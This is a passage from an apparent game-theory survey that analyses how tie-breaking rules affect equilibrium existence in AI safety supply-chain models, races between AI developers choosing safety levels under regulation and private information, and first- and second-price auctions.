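where n is the amount of data the provider collects and k is the amount the firm adds. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carries over to the firm's own task, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as data accumulates. The cost would be a if the model were perfectly trained, and b determines how much imperfect training adds. Each firm tops up the provider's contribution, n^ρ, to a target level, and collects nothing if the provider has already reached it.

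Tsoy proves that the provider's profit does not change abruptly where the firms stop collecting data. Suppose that ρ is ½, β is 1, the target is 10 and a unit of data costs a firm 1. The provider reaches the target alone when n is 100. Another unit of the provider's data saves each firm about 0.05 in data collection just below 100, and about 0.05 in accidents just above it. The two amounts match because a firm stops collecting when another unit of data is worth exactly what it costs. The provider receives a fixed share of these savings through the fee, so its profit has no jump or kink at 100.

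Smooth payoffs do not guarantee enough safety. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little because it receives only part of the benefit, but competition between the firms generally leads them to invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, not catastrophes.

This model has no ties because there is only one provider and the firms' products are imperfect substitutes. A firm with slightly lower costs sells slightly more, but does not take the whole market. Tsoy argues that if there were several providers and firms could switch freely between them, the providers would compete on price until none gained anything from serving its clients, as in Bertrand's model. Tsoy therefore proposes adding something that makes switching difficult, such as systems a firm has built around one provider's model.

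Switching costs do not always remove the jump, though. Suppose two providers charge the same price and have 50 customers each. If switching would cost every customer $1, a provider that cuts its price by 99 cents attracts nobody, but one that cuts it by $1.01 attracts all 50 of its rival's customers. The jump has moved from equal prices to a price gap of $1. If customers' switching costs are instead spread evenly from zero to $2, the payoff is continuous, because a cut of one cent attracts only a quarter of a customer on average and a cut of $1 attracts 25.

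The same reasoning applies to quality. A tiny lead makes sales jump only if many customers agree on which model is better and are all on the point of switching. If their needs and switching costs vary, sales rise gradually with the lead.

### When a partner can walk away

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar supply chain in which a payoff does jump. A generalist builds a model with safety level g. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to s. Their revenue rises with s, and they agree how to divide it before either invests. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either player. If either player drops out, both get zero.

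Suppose revenue equals the final safety level s, the players split it equally, and raising safety by x costs x². Without regulation, the generalist chooses a safety level of 0.25, the specialist raises it to 0.5, and each gets 0.1875 after costs.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist to reach a final safety level of 1. The specialist's payoff is then 0.5 − (1 − g)², which is negative unless g is at least about 0.293. The generalist gets nothing below that level and 0.414 on reaching it. Raising g further only adds to its costs, so its best choice is exactly the level at which the specialist is indifferent between staying and leaving.

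Laufer and colleagues assume that an indifferent specialist stays. If the specialist left instead, or tossed a coin, the generalist would have no best choice. It would get 0.410 by choosing 0.3 and slightly more by choosing 0.294, and its payoff would approach 0.414 as its choice neared the point where the specialist is indifferent. At that point, however, it would get at most half of 0.414. The assumption is not arbitrary, because staying is one of the specialist's best replies and the only one that allows an equilibrium in which the two do business. As in Simon and Zame's approach, the solution determines how the tie is broken, but here the specialist, one of the players, breaks it.

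A second requirement can make the tie irrelevant. If the law also requires the generalist to reach 0.5, the specialist and the generalist each get 0.25, so the specialist has a clear reason to stay. Both do better than they would without regulation, and final safety rises from 0.5 to 1.

Weak regulation of the specialist alone can instead lower final safety. Suppose the law requires 0.4 from the specialist and nothing from the generalist. The generalist can then invest nothing, let the specialist reach 0.4 alone and get a payoff of 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it gets by investing 0.25. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, the generalist's best choice switches from 0.25 to zero when the requirement passes 0.375.

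That sudden fall in safety happens because the generalist's payoff has two separate peaks, and a small change in the law alters which is higher. Payoffs are still continuous when the requirement is this low, so abrupt behaviour alone does not show that a payoff is discontinuous.

A partner's exit causes a jump in Laufer and colleagues' model but need not in Tsoy's, because the bargain happens at different times. Laufer and colleagues' players fix their shares in advance, so the generalist may still be making a good profit when the specialist is about to leave. Tsoy's provider agrees the fee after investing, and the fee depends on how much the firm stands to gain. As that gain shrinks to zero, so does the provider's margin, so losing the customer at that point costs the provider nothing. The same reasoning explains why there is no jump when price-setting firms with equal costs both charge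 $2.

### Which approach fits which payoff

A prize for the best model can still create a tie between developers. The rule for that tie is fixed if a buyer has announced it, but may be open if users choose for themselves. The other payoffs differ in the same respect:

| Payoff | At equality | Who settles it | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | The presumption does not apply | The Act, subject to the Commission's discretion | Take the rule as given |
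| Lighter duties for a "similarly safe" model | The model can qualify | The code, as applied by the developer and reviewed by the AI Office | Take the rule as given; rivals are rarely involved |
| Security exemption | The model is not exempt | The code, which specifies no method of comparison | Take the rule as given; Reny's test can fail |
| Duties triggered by similar models or better tests | A matter of judgement | The developer and the AI Office | Add uncertainty about the decision |
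| Access fees with a single provider | No jump | Bargaining | Use Glicksberg's theorem |
| Revenue shared with a specialist who may leave | The specialist stays | The specialist | Solve for the rule |
| Sales when customers are indifferent and can switch freely | Undetermined | The customers | Solve for the rule |

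## Does a tie only move a prize, or does it change the risk of disaster?

Price-setting firms with equal costs pass Reny's test partly because a tie only moves customers from one firm to the other. But in a race to build a dangerous technology, if the winner's precautions determine whether everyone suffers a disaster, breaking a tie in favor of the less careful competitor can harm both.

### A race between two teams

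*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Roussel and colleagues, whose moratorium model extends it, call it the first formal account of a race to the bottom on AI safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

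Each team i has a capability c_i and chooses a safety level s_i between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c_i − s_i, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s_w, the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to both teams. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the loser, where e, the enmity between the teams, is the share of that value a team loses when its rival succeeds instead. The expected payoffs are therefore s_w for the winner and (1 − e)s_w for the loser.

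Both payoffs in this race depend on the winner's safety, whereas in the race Pham and colleagues gave to language models, a setback wipes out only a company's own earnings.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. (Armstrong and colleagues also study teams that don't know this.) Call the more capable team the leader and the other the follower, and let D = c_1 − c_2 be the gap between their capabilities. The leader can be safer than the follower by up to D and still win. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the leader always wins, with a safety level of D/e if D is less than e, and with full safety otherwise.

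The formula comes from the follower's choice. If the leader's safety is s_1, the follower can win only with a safety level below s_1 − D, so winning is worth less than s_1 − D. Losing is worth (1 − e)s_1. The follower is content to lose as long as (1 − e)s_1 is at least s_1 − D, or equivalently, s_1 is at most D/e. Above that level, the follower would cut its safety and overtake the leader.

With e = 0.5 and D = 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues also average the risk over possible gaps. If e is still 0.5 and the two capabilities are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, their formula gives an average risk of about 42%.

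The follower's safety level does not appear in the formula, but in pure strategies the leader's choice of 0.4 makes sense only if the follower chooses exactly 0.2, or D(1 − e)/e in general. If the follower chose more, the leader could raise its own safety above 0.4 and still win, and if the follower chose less, the leader would lose at 0.4. The leader's safety is therefore higher by exactly D, and the two scores are tied.

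The result is therefore a tie. Armstrong and colleagues state no rule for ties, but because the leader always wins, it must win this one. In effect they use the leader-wins rule, which gives a tie to the more capable developer.

### The same race with a coin toss

The rest of the analysis goes beyond the paper but needs only arithmetic. The pair (0.4, 0.2) means that the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. Under the leader-wins rule, the leader gets 0.4 and the follower gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the leader lowers its safety, it still wins but is less likely to succeed. If it raises its safety, it loses and gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If the follower goes below 0.2, it wins but gets less than 0.2. If it goes above 0.2, it still loses and gets 0.2. Neither can gain by changing its safety, so (0.4, 0.2) is an equilibrium.

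Under the coin-toss rule, the leader gets 0.4 half the time and 0.1 the other half, which averages 0.25. By choosing 0.39 it wins for certain and gets 0.39, so (0.4, 0.2) is no longer an equilibrium. Nor is any other pair of fixed choices:

- If the scores are level, the leader gains by lowering its safety very slightly and winning for certain.
- If the leader is ahead, it gains by raising its safety a little while still winning. If it is already fully safe, the follower gains by dropping to just under 0.8 and overtaking.
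- If the follower is ahead, it gains by raising its safety a little while still winning.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) writes out the payoffs in full and uses another convention for ties. Its formula gives every team with the top score a payoff equal to its own safety level, so both tied teams are treated as winners. This makes no difference at (0.4, 0.2), because the follower gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses. At (1, 0.8), however, the teams would get 1 and 0.8. Either team would get less by lowering its safety, and the follower would get only 0.5 by raising it. Taken literally, the formula makes every tie with a leader's safety from 0.4 to 1 an equilibrium, including (1, 0.8), where the leader's AI poses no risk. The paper restates the result of D/e, which is the least safe of these ties.

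### An equilibrium that avoids the tie

The coin-toss race still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which can be constructed in the same way as Blume's for two firms with unequal costs. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the follower picks one uniformly at random between 0.2 and 0.3.

Suppose the leader considers raising its safety to 0.4 + t, where t is between 0 and 0.1. It then wins only if the follower's safety is above 0.2 + t, which has probability 1 − 10t. When it loses, the follower's safety is between 0.2 and 0.2 + t, or 0.2 + t/2 on average, and the leader gets half of that. Its expected payoff is

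(0.4 + t)(1 − 10t) + 10t × 0.5 × (0.2 + t/2) = 0.4 − 2t − 7.5t².

For safety levels between 0.4 and 0.5, the leader's payoff is largest at t = 0, where its safety is 0.4. For example, raising safety from 0.4 to 0.45 would lower its payoff from 0.4 to about 0.28. Above 0.5 the leader always loses and gets 0.125, and below 0.4 it wins with less safety than it could have had. Its best choice is therefore 0.4.

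The follower gets a payoff of 0.2 from any safety level above 0.2, because it loses to a leader with a safety level of 0.4. At exactly 0.2, it gets 0.2 whether it wins or loses the coin toss, and below 0.2 it wins but gets less. It therefore has no reason to change its strategy. The scores tie only if the follower picks exactly 0.2, which has probability zero.

The leader wins for certain and the risk of disaster is 0.6, as Armstrong and colleagues describe. Here the follower's unpredictability deters the leader from being safer, whereas under the leader-wins rule a follower at exactly 0.2 is enough to deter it.

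### Why the coin toss fails Reny's test

Reny's test fails under the coin toss, so this equilibrium had to be constructed directly. When the teams' scores tie, the leader is safer by D, so a coin toss makes the less careful team the winner half the time.

The effect is clearest at (0.3, 0.1), which is also a tie. If the leader lowers its safety slightly, it wins, and the payoffs are close to 0.3 for the leader and 0.15 for the follower. As the leader's safety rises back to 0.3, the coin toss begins and both payoffs drop:

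| At (0.3, 0.1) | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader wins | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| Follower wins | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Coin toss | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.8 |

The follower is worse off even though it now has a chance of winning, because with a safety level of only 0.1 it would rather see the leader succeed. Reciprocal upper semicontinuity fails here because it requires someone's payoff to rise when another's drops.

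Better-reply security fails at the same point. The pair (0.3, 0.1) is not an equilibrium under the coin toss, so better-reply security requires that some team can secure more than its payoff in the limit, which is 0.3 for the leader and 0.15 for the follower. The leader can't get more than 0.3 against a follower at 0.1, because it loses at any higher safety level. The follower can't get more than 0.15 against a leader at 0.3, and it gets that by losing. Mixed strategies don't help, since they only average these payoffs.

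The failure is more than a weakness of one version of the test. Let the leader choose 0.3 and the follower pick uniformly between 0.1 and 0.1 + h. If the leader raises its safety by t, up to h, its payoff becomes

0.3 + t(1 − 0.25/h) − 0.75t²/h,

which is largest at t = 0 whenever h is at most 0.25. The follower gets 0.15 by losing and would get less than 0.1 by winning. Each such h therefore gives an equilibrium. As h shrinks to zero, these equilibria approach (0.3, 0.1), which is not one. The set of non-equilibria is thus not open, and none of the conditions in Reny's family can hold in a game with that property.

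Under the leader-wins rule, by contrast, the race passes Monteiro and Page's version of the test, which requires a secure replacement for every choice and a total payoff that never drops suddenly. For the leader, and for a follower above 0.2, the replacement is a slightly lower safety level. For a follower at 0.2 or below, the replacement is 0.2. At that level the follower gets half the leader's safety if the leader is at 0.4 or below, and 0.2 if the leader is above 0.4. Both amounts are 0.2 when the leader is at 0.4, so the payoff has no jump.

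The total payoff is (2 − e)s_w, or 1.5 times the winner's safety in the example. The leader is the safer team at every tie, so awarding it the tie always gives the larger total, and the total never drops suddenly. Payoffs are also quasiconcave, so Reny's theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium as well as a mixed one.

The same replacements work under the coin toss, and the race fails the test only on the total payoff. It fails there because the coin toss averages the safety of the two teams, so a tie changes the risk of disaster.

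The loss from a coin toss grows if disaster is worse than losing everything. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival's success is at most as bad as a disaster. If we add the catastrophe cost C from Roussel and colleagues' model, each payoff at (0.3, 0.1) falls by a further 0.1C when the coin toss begins, because the risk rises by 0.1. The follower also becomes more reluctant to overtake, so the highest safety the leader can maintain rises to D(1 + C)/e. With C = 1, it doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

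### When a tie does only move the prize

If the teams are equally capable, D is zero, and teams with tied scores have equal safety levels. A coin toss then affects only who gets the prize. The total payoff is the same whoever wins, and a team at any positive safety level can choose a slightly lower one, so the race passes the test under the coin toss.

If both teams choose the same safety level s above zero, each expects a payoff of 0.75s but could get almost s by being slightly less safe. In equilibrium, both teams therefore choose no safety at all, and disaster is certain. This is Bertrand's price competition with safety in place of the profit margin. So the case where an existence theorem applies most easily can also be the most dangerous.

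A tie can also leave the risk unchanged when the teams differ in capability, if the loser's precautions matter too. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) considers races in which both states run hazardous tests along the way. Overall safety in these races is a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. If the weights are equal, overall safety is (s_1 + s_2)/2 whoever wins, so a coin toss no longer lowers the total payoff.

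With e = 0.5, the other part of the test also holds. The only difficult case is a follower at zero safety, which can't go lower to avoid a tie. If it switches to full safety, it loses and gets (s_1 + 1)/4, which is at least the s_1/2 it could get by winning at zero. A mixed equilibrium therefore exists under the coin toss. But this existence result is no reason to prefer such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk rises as the loser's precautions count for more, because each state bears less of the consequence of its own carelessness.

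### What a little noise implies about the tie

In their main model, Emery-Xu and colleagues add logistic noise to the race of Armstrong and colleagues. They prove that when capabilities are public, there is exactly one pure equilibrium at every level of noise. As the noise vanishes, the leader's safety approaches D/e and the follower's approaches D(1 − e)/e, which gives the same tie as before. The developers' payoffs approach those under the leader-wins rule.

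The limit is not a coin toss because the leader keeps a small lead, which shrinks along with the noise but more slowly. If p is the leader's probability of winning and σ measures the noise, the first-order conditions are

1 − p = σ/(s_1 − (1 − e)s_2) and s_2 = (1 − e)s_1 + σ/p.

Each team's payoff has a single peak in its own safety level, so these conditions do identify best replies. With e = 0.5 and D = 0.2, solving them numerically gives:

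| Noise σ | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 96% |
| 0.001 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 99.7% |

The scores become level only in the limit, and by then the leader is certain to win. Its payoff approaches 0.4, whereas a coin toss at the limit would give it 0.25. "The leader wins ties" can be shorthand for a leader that stays just far enough ahead, as with the rule that sends every customer to the low-cost firm.

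### A legal minimum and a race with no equilibrium

So far the choice of rule has changed the form of the equilibrium but not the outcome. A minimum safety standard can change that. Suppose the law requires both teams to choose a safety level of at least m, where m is above D(1 − e)/e and m + D is at most 1. In the example, m is above 0.2 and at most 0.8. The race then has no equilibrium under the coin toss, even in mixed strategies.

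The reason is easiest to see at m = 0.3. The follower can't choose a safety level below 0.3, so the leader is certain to win with any level below 0.5. The leader wants to be as close to 0.5 as possible without reaching it. This resembles the example of the psychologists at the state border, where a legal limit stopped one competitor and the other had no best location short of it. But here the leader might also choose a level above 0.5 and hope that the follower has gone higher too, so a proof has to rule out random choices at higher levels.

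To compare the teams' choices directly, we define a level for each team. The leader's level is its own safety, and the follower's level is s_2 + D, the leader's safety that would tie with the follower's choice. The team with the lower level wins, and the follower's level is never below m + D. Suppose an equilibrium exists.

1. The leader never chooses a level below m + D. It would win for certain there, but it would also win for certain at a slightly higher level that is still below m + D, and would be safer.
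2. At every level x from m + D upwards, both teams prefer a narrow win to a loss. The leader gets almost x by winning narrowly and (1 − e)(x − D) by losing. The follower gets almost x − D by winning and (1 − e)x by losing. Winning is better for the follower if x is above D/e, and m + D is above D/e because m is above D(1 − e)/e.
3. Both teams' strategies must have the same highest level, T. If one team's highest level were above the other's, its choices in between would lose for certain. It would do better just below the rival's highest level, where it would sometimes win. (If the rival's highest level were m + D, the follower couldn't go below it, but it could match it and have an even chance.)
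4. T can't be m + D. Both teams would then choose that level for certain and tie, and the leader would gain by going slightly lower.
5. T can't be higher than m + D either. If both teams chose T with positive probability, each would gain by going slightly below it. So at least one team has no atom at T. Its rival's choices close to T then almost always lose, and step 2 implies that some level a little further down is better by a fixed amount. The rival would therefore not choose levels close to T, which contradicts the definition of T.

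No equilibrium is possible. The idea of comparing the highest choices in the two strategies comes from Kartik, who uses it for price competition with unequal costs.

With the minimum, the coin-toss race also fails the part of the test it used to pass. At (0.5, 0.3) the follower expects 0.275, the average of 0.3 from winning and 0.25 from losing. If the leader lowers its safety slightly, the follower loses and gets just under 0.25. Without the law, the follower could restore its chances by lowering its own safety, but now it has no choice that secures more than 0.25.

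The leader-wins rule restores an equilibrium at (0.5, 0.3). The leader gets 0.5 and would get only 0.15 if it were any safer. The follower gets 0.25 and can't overtake the leader. The risk of disaster is 0.5, lower than the 0.6 without a minimum.

The coin toss gives almost the same prediction if one accepts an approximate equilibrium. At (0.499, 0.3), the leader wins and gets 0.499. It could gain just under 0.001 at most by changing its choice, and the follower can't gain anything. Adding noise gives a similar result. With σ = 0.001, the follower stays at the minimum, and the leader chooses 0.494 and wins 99.7% of the time. The lack of an exact equilibrium doesn't mean that the law makes the race unstable or more dangerous. The leader still does best by staying barely ahead, but the coin-toss model has no smallest lead for it to choose.

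The result also depends on the minimum safety level. If the minimum is at or below 0.2, the mixed equilibrium with a leader's safety of 0.4 still exists. If it is above 0.8, the leader can be fully safe and still certain to win, so an equilibrium exists under either rule. If the teams are equally capable, an equilibrium also exists with a minimum of 0.3. Both teams choose 0.3, because neither can legally go lower and a team that went higher would lose.

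The cases with e = 0.5 are:

| Gap D | Legal minimum | Tie-breaking rule | Passes the test? | Equilibrium | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | Leader wins | Yes | Pure, including (0.4, 0.2) | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0.2 | None | Coin toss | No | Mixed only | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 0 | None | Coin toss | Yes | Both choose 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Leader wins | Yes | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Coin toss | No | None, but (0.499, 0.3) is close | About 0.5 |
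| 0 | 0.3 | Coin toss | Yes | Both choose 0.3 | 0.7 |

### Which equilibrium the teams would choose

The table gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 because the race without a minimum has many equilibria. Under the leader-wins rule, there is an equilibrium for each leader's safety level s from 0.2 to 0.4, with the follower choosing s − 0.2. The leader can't be safer without losing. The follower could win only by going below s − 0.2, and winning that way is worth no more to it than the s/2 it gets by losing. At the lowest of these equilibria, (0.2, 0), the follower takes no precautions, and the leader has to stay at 0.2 to beat it. Under the coin toss, the same range of outcomes occurs when the follower randomises just above s − 0.2.

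No equilibrium lies outside the range. A leader with safety below 0.2 could raise it and still win, and the argument about the highest level rules out anything above 0.4.

Weak dominance selects among these equilibria, which an existence theorem does not do. For the follower, a safety level of 0.21 is never worse than any level of 0.2 or below, and is sometimes better. If the leader is safe enough for the follower to win at 0.21, the follower prefers winning at that level to winning at a lower one. If the follower could win only at the lower level, it does better by choosing 0.21 and letting the leader win. If it would lose at either level, its payoff is the same. In cases involving a tie, 0.21 is again no worse.

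A follower that avoids weakly dominated choices therefore stays above 0.2. The leader can then win for certain at 0.4, so 0.4 is the only outcome left. Avoiding dominated choices also rules out the pair (0.4, 0.2), because 0.21 dominates 0.2. In the equilibrium that remains, the leader chooses 0.4 and the follower randomises just above 0.2, as in the coin-toss equilibrium. Kartik's result for price competition has the same form, where only the highest of Blume's equilibrium prices survives and the weaker firm must randomise to support it.

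Adding noise and letting it shrink to zero also selects 0.4. A follower with even a small chance of winning has a reason not to be reckless, because it might win and then face the risk from its own AI.

These are good reasons to expect 0.4 from teams that choose their safety levels freely and calculate well. They are weaker if the follower's safety is low for some other reason, such as a shortage of safety researchers, because the leader's best reply to a follower stuck at zero is still 0.2.

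The choice of equilibrium also affects the model's policy conclusions. Armstrong and colleagues find that less enmity always reduces the risk. If e falls from 1 to 0.5 while D stays at 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.2 to 0.4 by the formula D/e. But the lowest equilibrium, in which the leader's safety is D, exists at every level of enmity, and reducing enmity has no effect on the risk there.

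The windfall clause that Bova and colleagues study works the same way. Developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits, which makes losing less bad relative to winning. Suppose each team pledges half the prize and values donated money at 80% of money it keeps. By their formula, effective enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.28, and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. At the lowest equilibrium, the leader's safety would remain 0.2.

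A minimum standard removes the dangerous equilibria. With a standard of m = 0.1, the leader's safety can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4, and with m = 0.2 it can only be 0.4. The coin-toss race still has its mixed equilibrium at m = 0.2, so a regulator who knew D and e could use that standard to settle the leader's safety at 0.4. Any higher standard, up to 0.8, would leave the coin-toss race with no equilibrium.

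The average risk depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. If teams with capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 always reached the lowest equilibrium, the leader's safety would equal the gap in capability, which averages one third. The average risk would then be about 67%, compared with 42% under Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

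## Does private information make ties too rare to matter?

The race between two teams led to exact ties because each team knew the other's capability and could aim for the safety level that made their scores equal. Real developers rarely know that much. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the Manhattan Project and the Soviet bioweapons programme were both very secret, and they think competitors in such races are unlikely to know each other's capabilities.

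Private information seems to remove the problem of ties. Suppose each developer privately knows its own capability, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 0.4. Two independent capabilities then match with probability zero. If ties never happen, it doesn't matter whether a coin toss or the leader-wins rule would break them.

The argument has a gap because ties depend on scores, which developers partly choose. If every developer with a capability above 0.1 adjusted its safety to score exactly 0.1, they would all tie, however much their capabilities differed. So we need to check that developers' equilibrium choices give them different scores.

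### The race when capabilities are hidden

Armstrong and colleagues solve their race model for two more cases. In one, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They compare this to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Both teams then choose the same safety level, but their scores differ because their capabilities differ. Being slightly less safe makes a team only slightly more likely to win, so payoffs have no jump and Glicksberg's theorem applies.

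Suppose enmity e is 0.5, capabilities range from 0 to 0.4, and both teams choose the same safety level s. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/0.4, or 2.5 percentage points. Winning is worth 0.5s more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by 0.0125s. The cut also lowers the expected payoff by 0.005, because the team would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now 0.01 less likely to be safe. The two effects are equal at s = 0.4, which leaves a 60% risk of disaster. With n teams and capabilities from 0 to µ, this safety level is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

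In the other case, each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's. The equilibrium safety level is x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. In the example this is 2x/3, so a team's score is x/3, which rises strictly with capability.

To check this, suppose the rival follows the formula and a team with capability x aims for a score of z/3. The team's safety is then x − z/3, and it beats every rival whose capability is below z, which has probability z/0.4. If it loses to a rival with capability y, it gets half of that rival's safety, or y/3. Averaged over all rivals, its expected payoff is

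(xz − z²/2 + 0.4²/6)/0.4,

which is largest at z = x. The team can do no better than to score x/3.

The argument about ties holds here because the rival's score is continuously distributed, so no choice of safety gives a positive probability of a tie. The tie-breaking rule affects neither the equilibrium payoffs nor the payoff from any deviation, and the equilibrium therefore holds under every such rule.

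The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages two thirds of 0.4, or 0.267, so its safety averages 0.178 and the risk of disaster is about 82%. If both capabilities are public, the gap averages 0.133, the formula D/e gives an average safety of 0.267, and the risk is about 73%. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks for wider ranges of capability:

| Capabilities range from 0 to | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
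|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but the order of the other two columns changes. When capabilities are private, only a team with low capability takes risks, so the winner has taken risks only if both teams have low capability. The probability of this falls quickly as the range of capabilities widens. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, and the probability of this falls more slowly.

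The public column is based on a leader's safety of D/e. If the teams always reached the least safe equilibrium, where the leader's safety is only D, the risk in the top row would be 87%, and private information would be safer than public information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to all three cases through the logistic curve. They call a race more decisive when a small lead makes winning much more likely, and they find that such races are usually more dangerous. When nobody knows any capability, noise of σ = 0.1 makes a small cut in safety only about two thirds as effective at raising the chance of winning. By their formula, safety in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the risk falls from 60% to 40%.

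They also find that when capabilities are published, rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart but cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually less risky than private information.

### Auctions in which each bidder knows its own value

Auctions are the setting in which economists have studied most closely whether private information removes ties. In a private-value auction, what an item is worth to a bidder doesn't depend on what the other bidders know. Jackson and Swinkels (2005) prove in *Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions* that an equilibrium exists for a wide class of these auctions and that the set of equilibria doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule.

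Their 1999 working paper explains the idea behind the proof. The proof begins with an equilibrium under a specially chosen tie-breaking rule, as Simon and Zame's approach does. It then shows that contested ties have probability zero in that equilibrium, so a coin toss can replace the special rule.

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both bid $3 with positive probability. Winning the tie makes no difference to a bidder whose value is exactly $3, but no single value has positive probability, so almost every bidder who bids $3 has a value above $3. Any such bidder who might lose the tie would gain by bidding slightly more, so the tie cannot be part of an equilibrium.

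This step assumes that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. Jackson and Swinkels give an example in which one bidder's value is between 2 and 3 and the other's is between 4 and 5. Both always bid 4, and the special rule always gives the item to the second bidder. The first bidder is willing to keep bidding 4 because they lose every tie. Similarly, a high-cost firm can price below its own cost if it relies on its rival to take all the customers. Jackson and Swinkels exclude such equilibria.

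With private values, a bidder who could match a bid that a rival often makes can always do about as well by bidding slightly more or slightly less, so breaking ties by coin toss does not make any new deviation profitable.

The values need not be independent. In another of their examples, two values are spread evenly over all pairs that add up to less than 12, so a bidder with a value near 12 knows that the rival's is near zero. An equilibrium still exists, but bids cannot rise steadily with value in it, because the bidder with a value near 12 would need to bid almost nothing.

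The class also includes a research race in which each firm privately knows what a patent is worth to it, every firm pays for its own research, and one firm starts with a known lead. Private information can thus make the tie-breaking rule irrelevant for AI developers that compete only by spending and care only about their own prize.

The race model of Armstrong and colleagues is outside this class even when capabilities are private, because the loser's payoff depends on how safe the winner is, so its equilibrium needed a separate check.

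### When ties come back

Continuous capabilities do not prevent ties if whoever chooses the winner sees only coarse information. Suppose a government awards a $100 million contract to the developer with the higher published grade, and each of four grades is equally likely. Two developers with independent grades tie a quarter of the time. If a coin toss breaks ties, moving one grade above a tied rival raises a developer's expected revenue by $50 million, but if the government favours that developer at ties, moving up adds nothing. With only four grades, an equilibrium exists under either rule, but the rule affects how hard the developers compete.

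If the developers know only their own grades but exact scores decide the winner, ties remain improbable. The situation then resembles the race in which nobody knows any capability.

A deeper problem arises when a bidder's value depends on what a rival knows. In an example by Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2002), in *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information*, two bidders each privately see a number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The numbers are independent. In a first-price auction, the item is worth

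5 + (own number) − 4 × (rival's number)

to each bidder, so a high number for the rival is bad news. Ties might seem impossible here, since the numbers are continuous. Yet under a coin toss the auction has no equilibrium at all.

The reason is easiest to see when both bidders use the same strategy. A bidder with a higher number gains more from winning and so bids at least as much. Let b be the lowest bid. It can't be above 4⅓, which is the average value of the item if the bidder with the higher number always wins (5 + ⅔ − 4 × ⅓). Otherwise the bidders would lose money on average. There are two possibilities:

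- Each bidder bids b with positive probability. They then sometimes tie, and winning the tie is worth more to a bidder with a higher number. At most one number makes a bidder indifferent. A bidder who values winning the tie at more than b gains by bidding slightly more, and one who values it at less gains by bidding lower.
- Each bidder bids b with probability zero. A bidder with a number near 0 then almost never wins and expects almost nothing. By bidding a little above b, this bidder would beat only rivals with very low numbers. Against them the item is worth nearly 5, so the bidder would make a profit.

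There is no equilibrium without ties, because the bidders with the lowest numbers would want to compete harder, and none with ties, because the tied bidders would want to break the tie.

The 2002 paper originally claimed that no tie-breaking rule would produce an equilibrium unless it used the bidders' private information. Andreas Blume found a counterexample in which bidder 1 wins every tie. Bidder 2 always bids 3.5, while bidder 1 bids 3.5 when its number is at least 0.5 and slightly less otherwise. Bidder 2 so wins only when bidder 1's number is below 0.5, and would lose money by outbidding bidder 1 the rest of the time. *Supplement to Corrigendum to “Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information”* (2004) accepts the correction and confirms that no equilibrium exists when both bidders have a chance of winning a tie. It also alters the auction slightly so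 that no tie-breaking rule based on bids alone produces an equilibrium.

Equilibrium can also fail when bidders have information about each other's values. Fang and Morris (2006), in *Multidimensional private value auctions*, let each bidder know their own value and see a noisy signal of the rival's value. The values are independent, but each can take only three levels, so Jackson and Swinkels' result does not apply. Fang and Morris break ties in favor of the bidder with the higher value and find that a first-price auction may still have no equilibrium. A second-price auction, in which the winner pays the loser's bid, always has one, because bidding one's own value is best whatever the signal.

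### Letting tied players report what they know

Jackson (2005), in *Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions*, proves that a second-price auction can lack both symmetric equilibria and equilibria without weakly dominated bids when the item's value has a private and a shared component. This can happen with any mixture of the two, given suitable information. Equilibria of both kinds exist if the value is entirely private or entirely shared.

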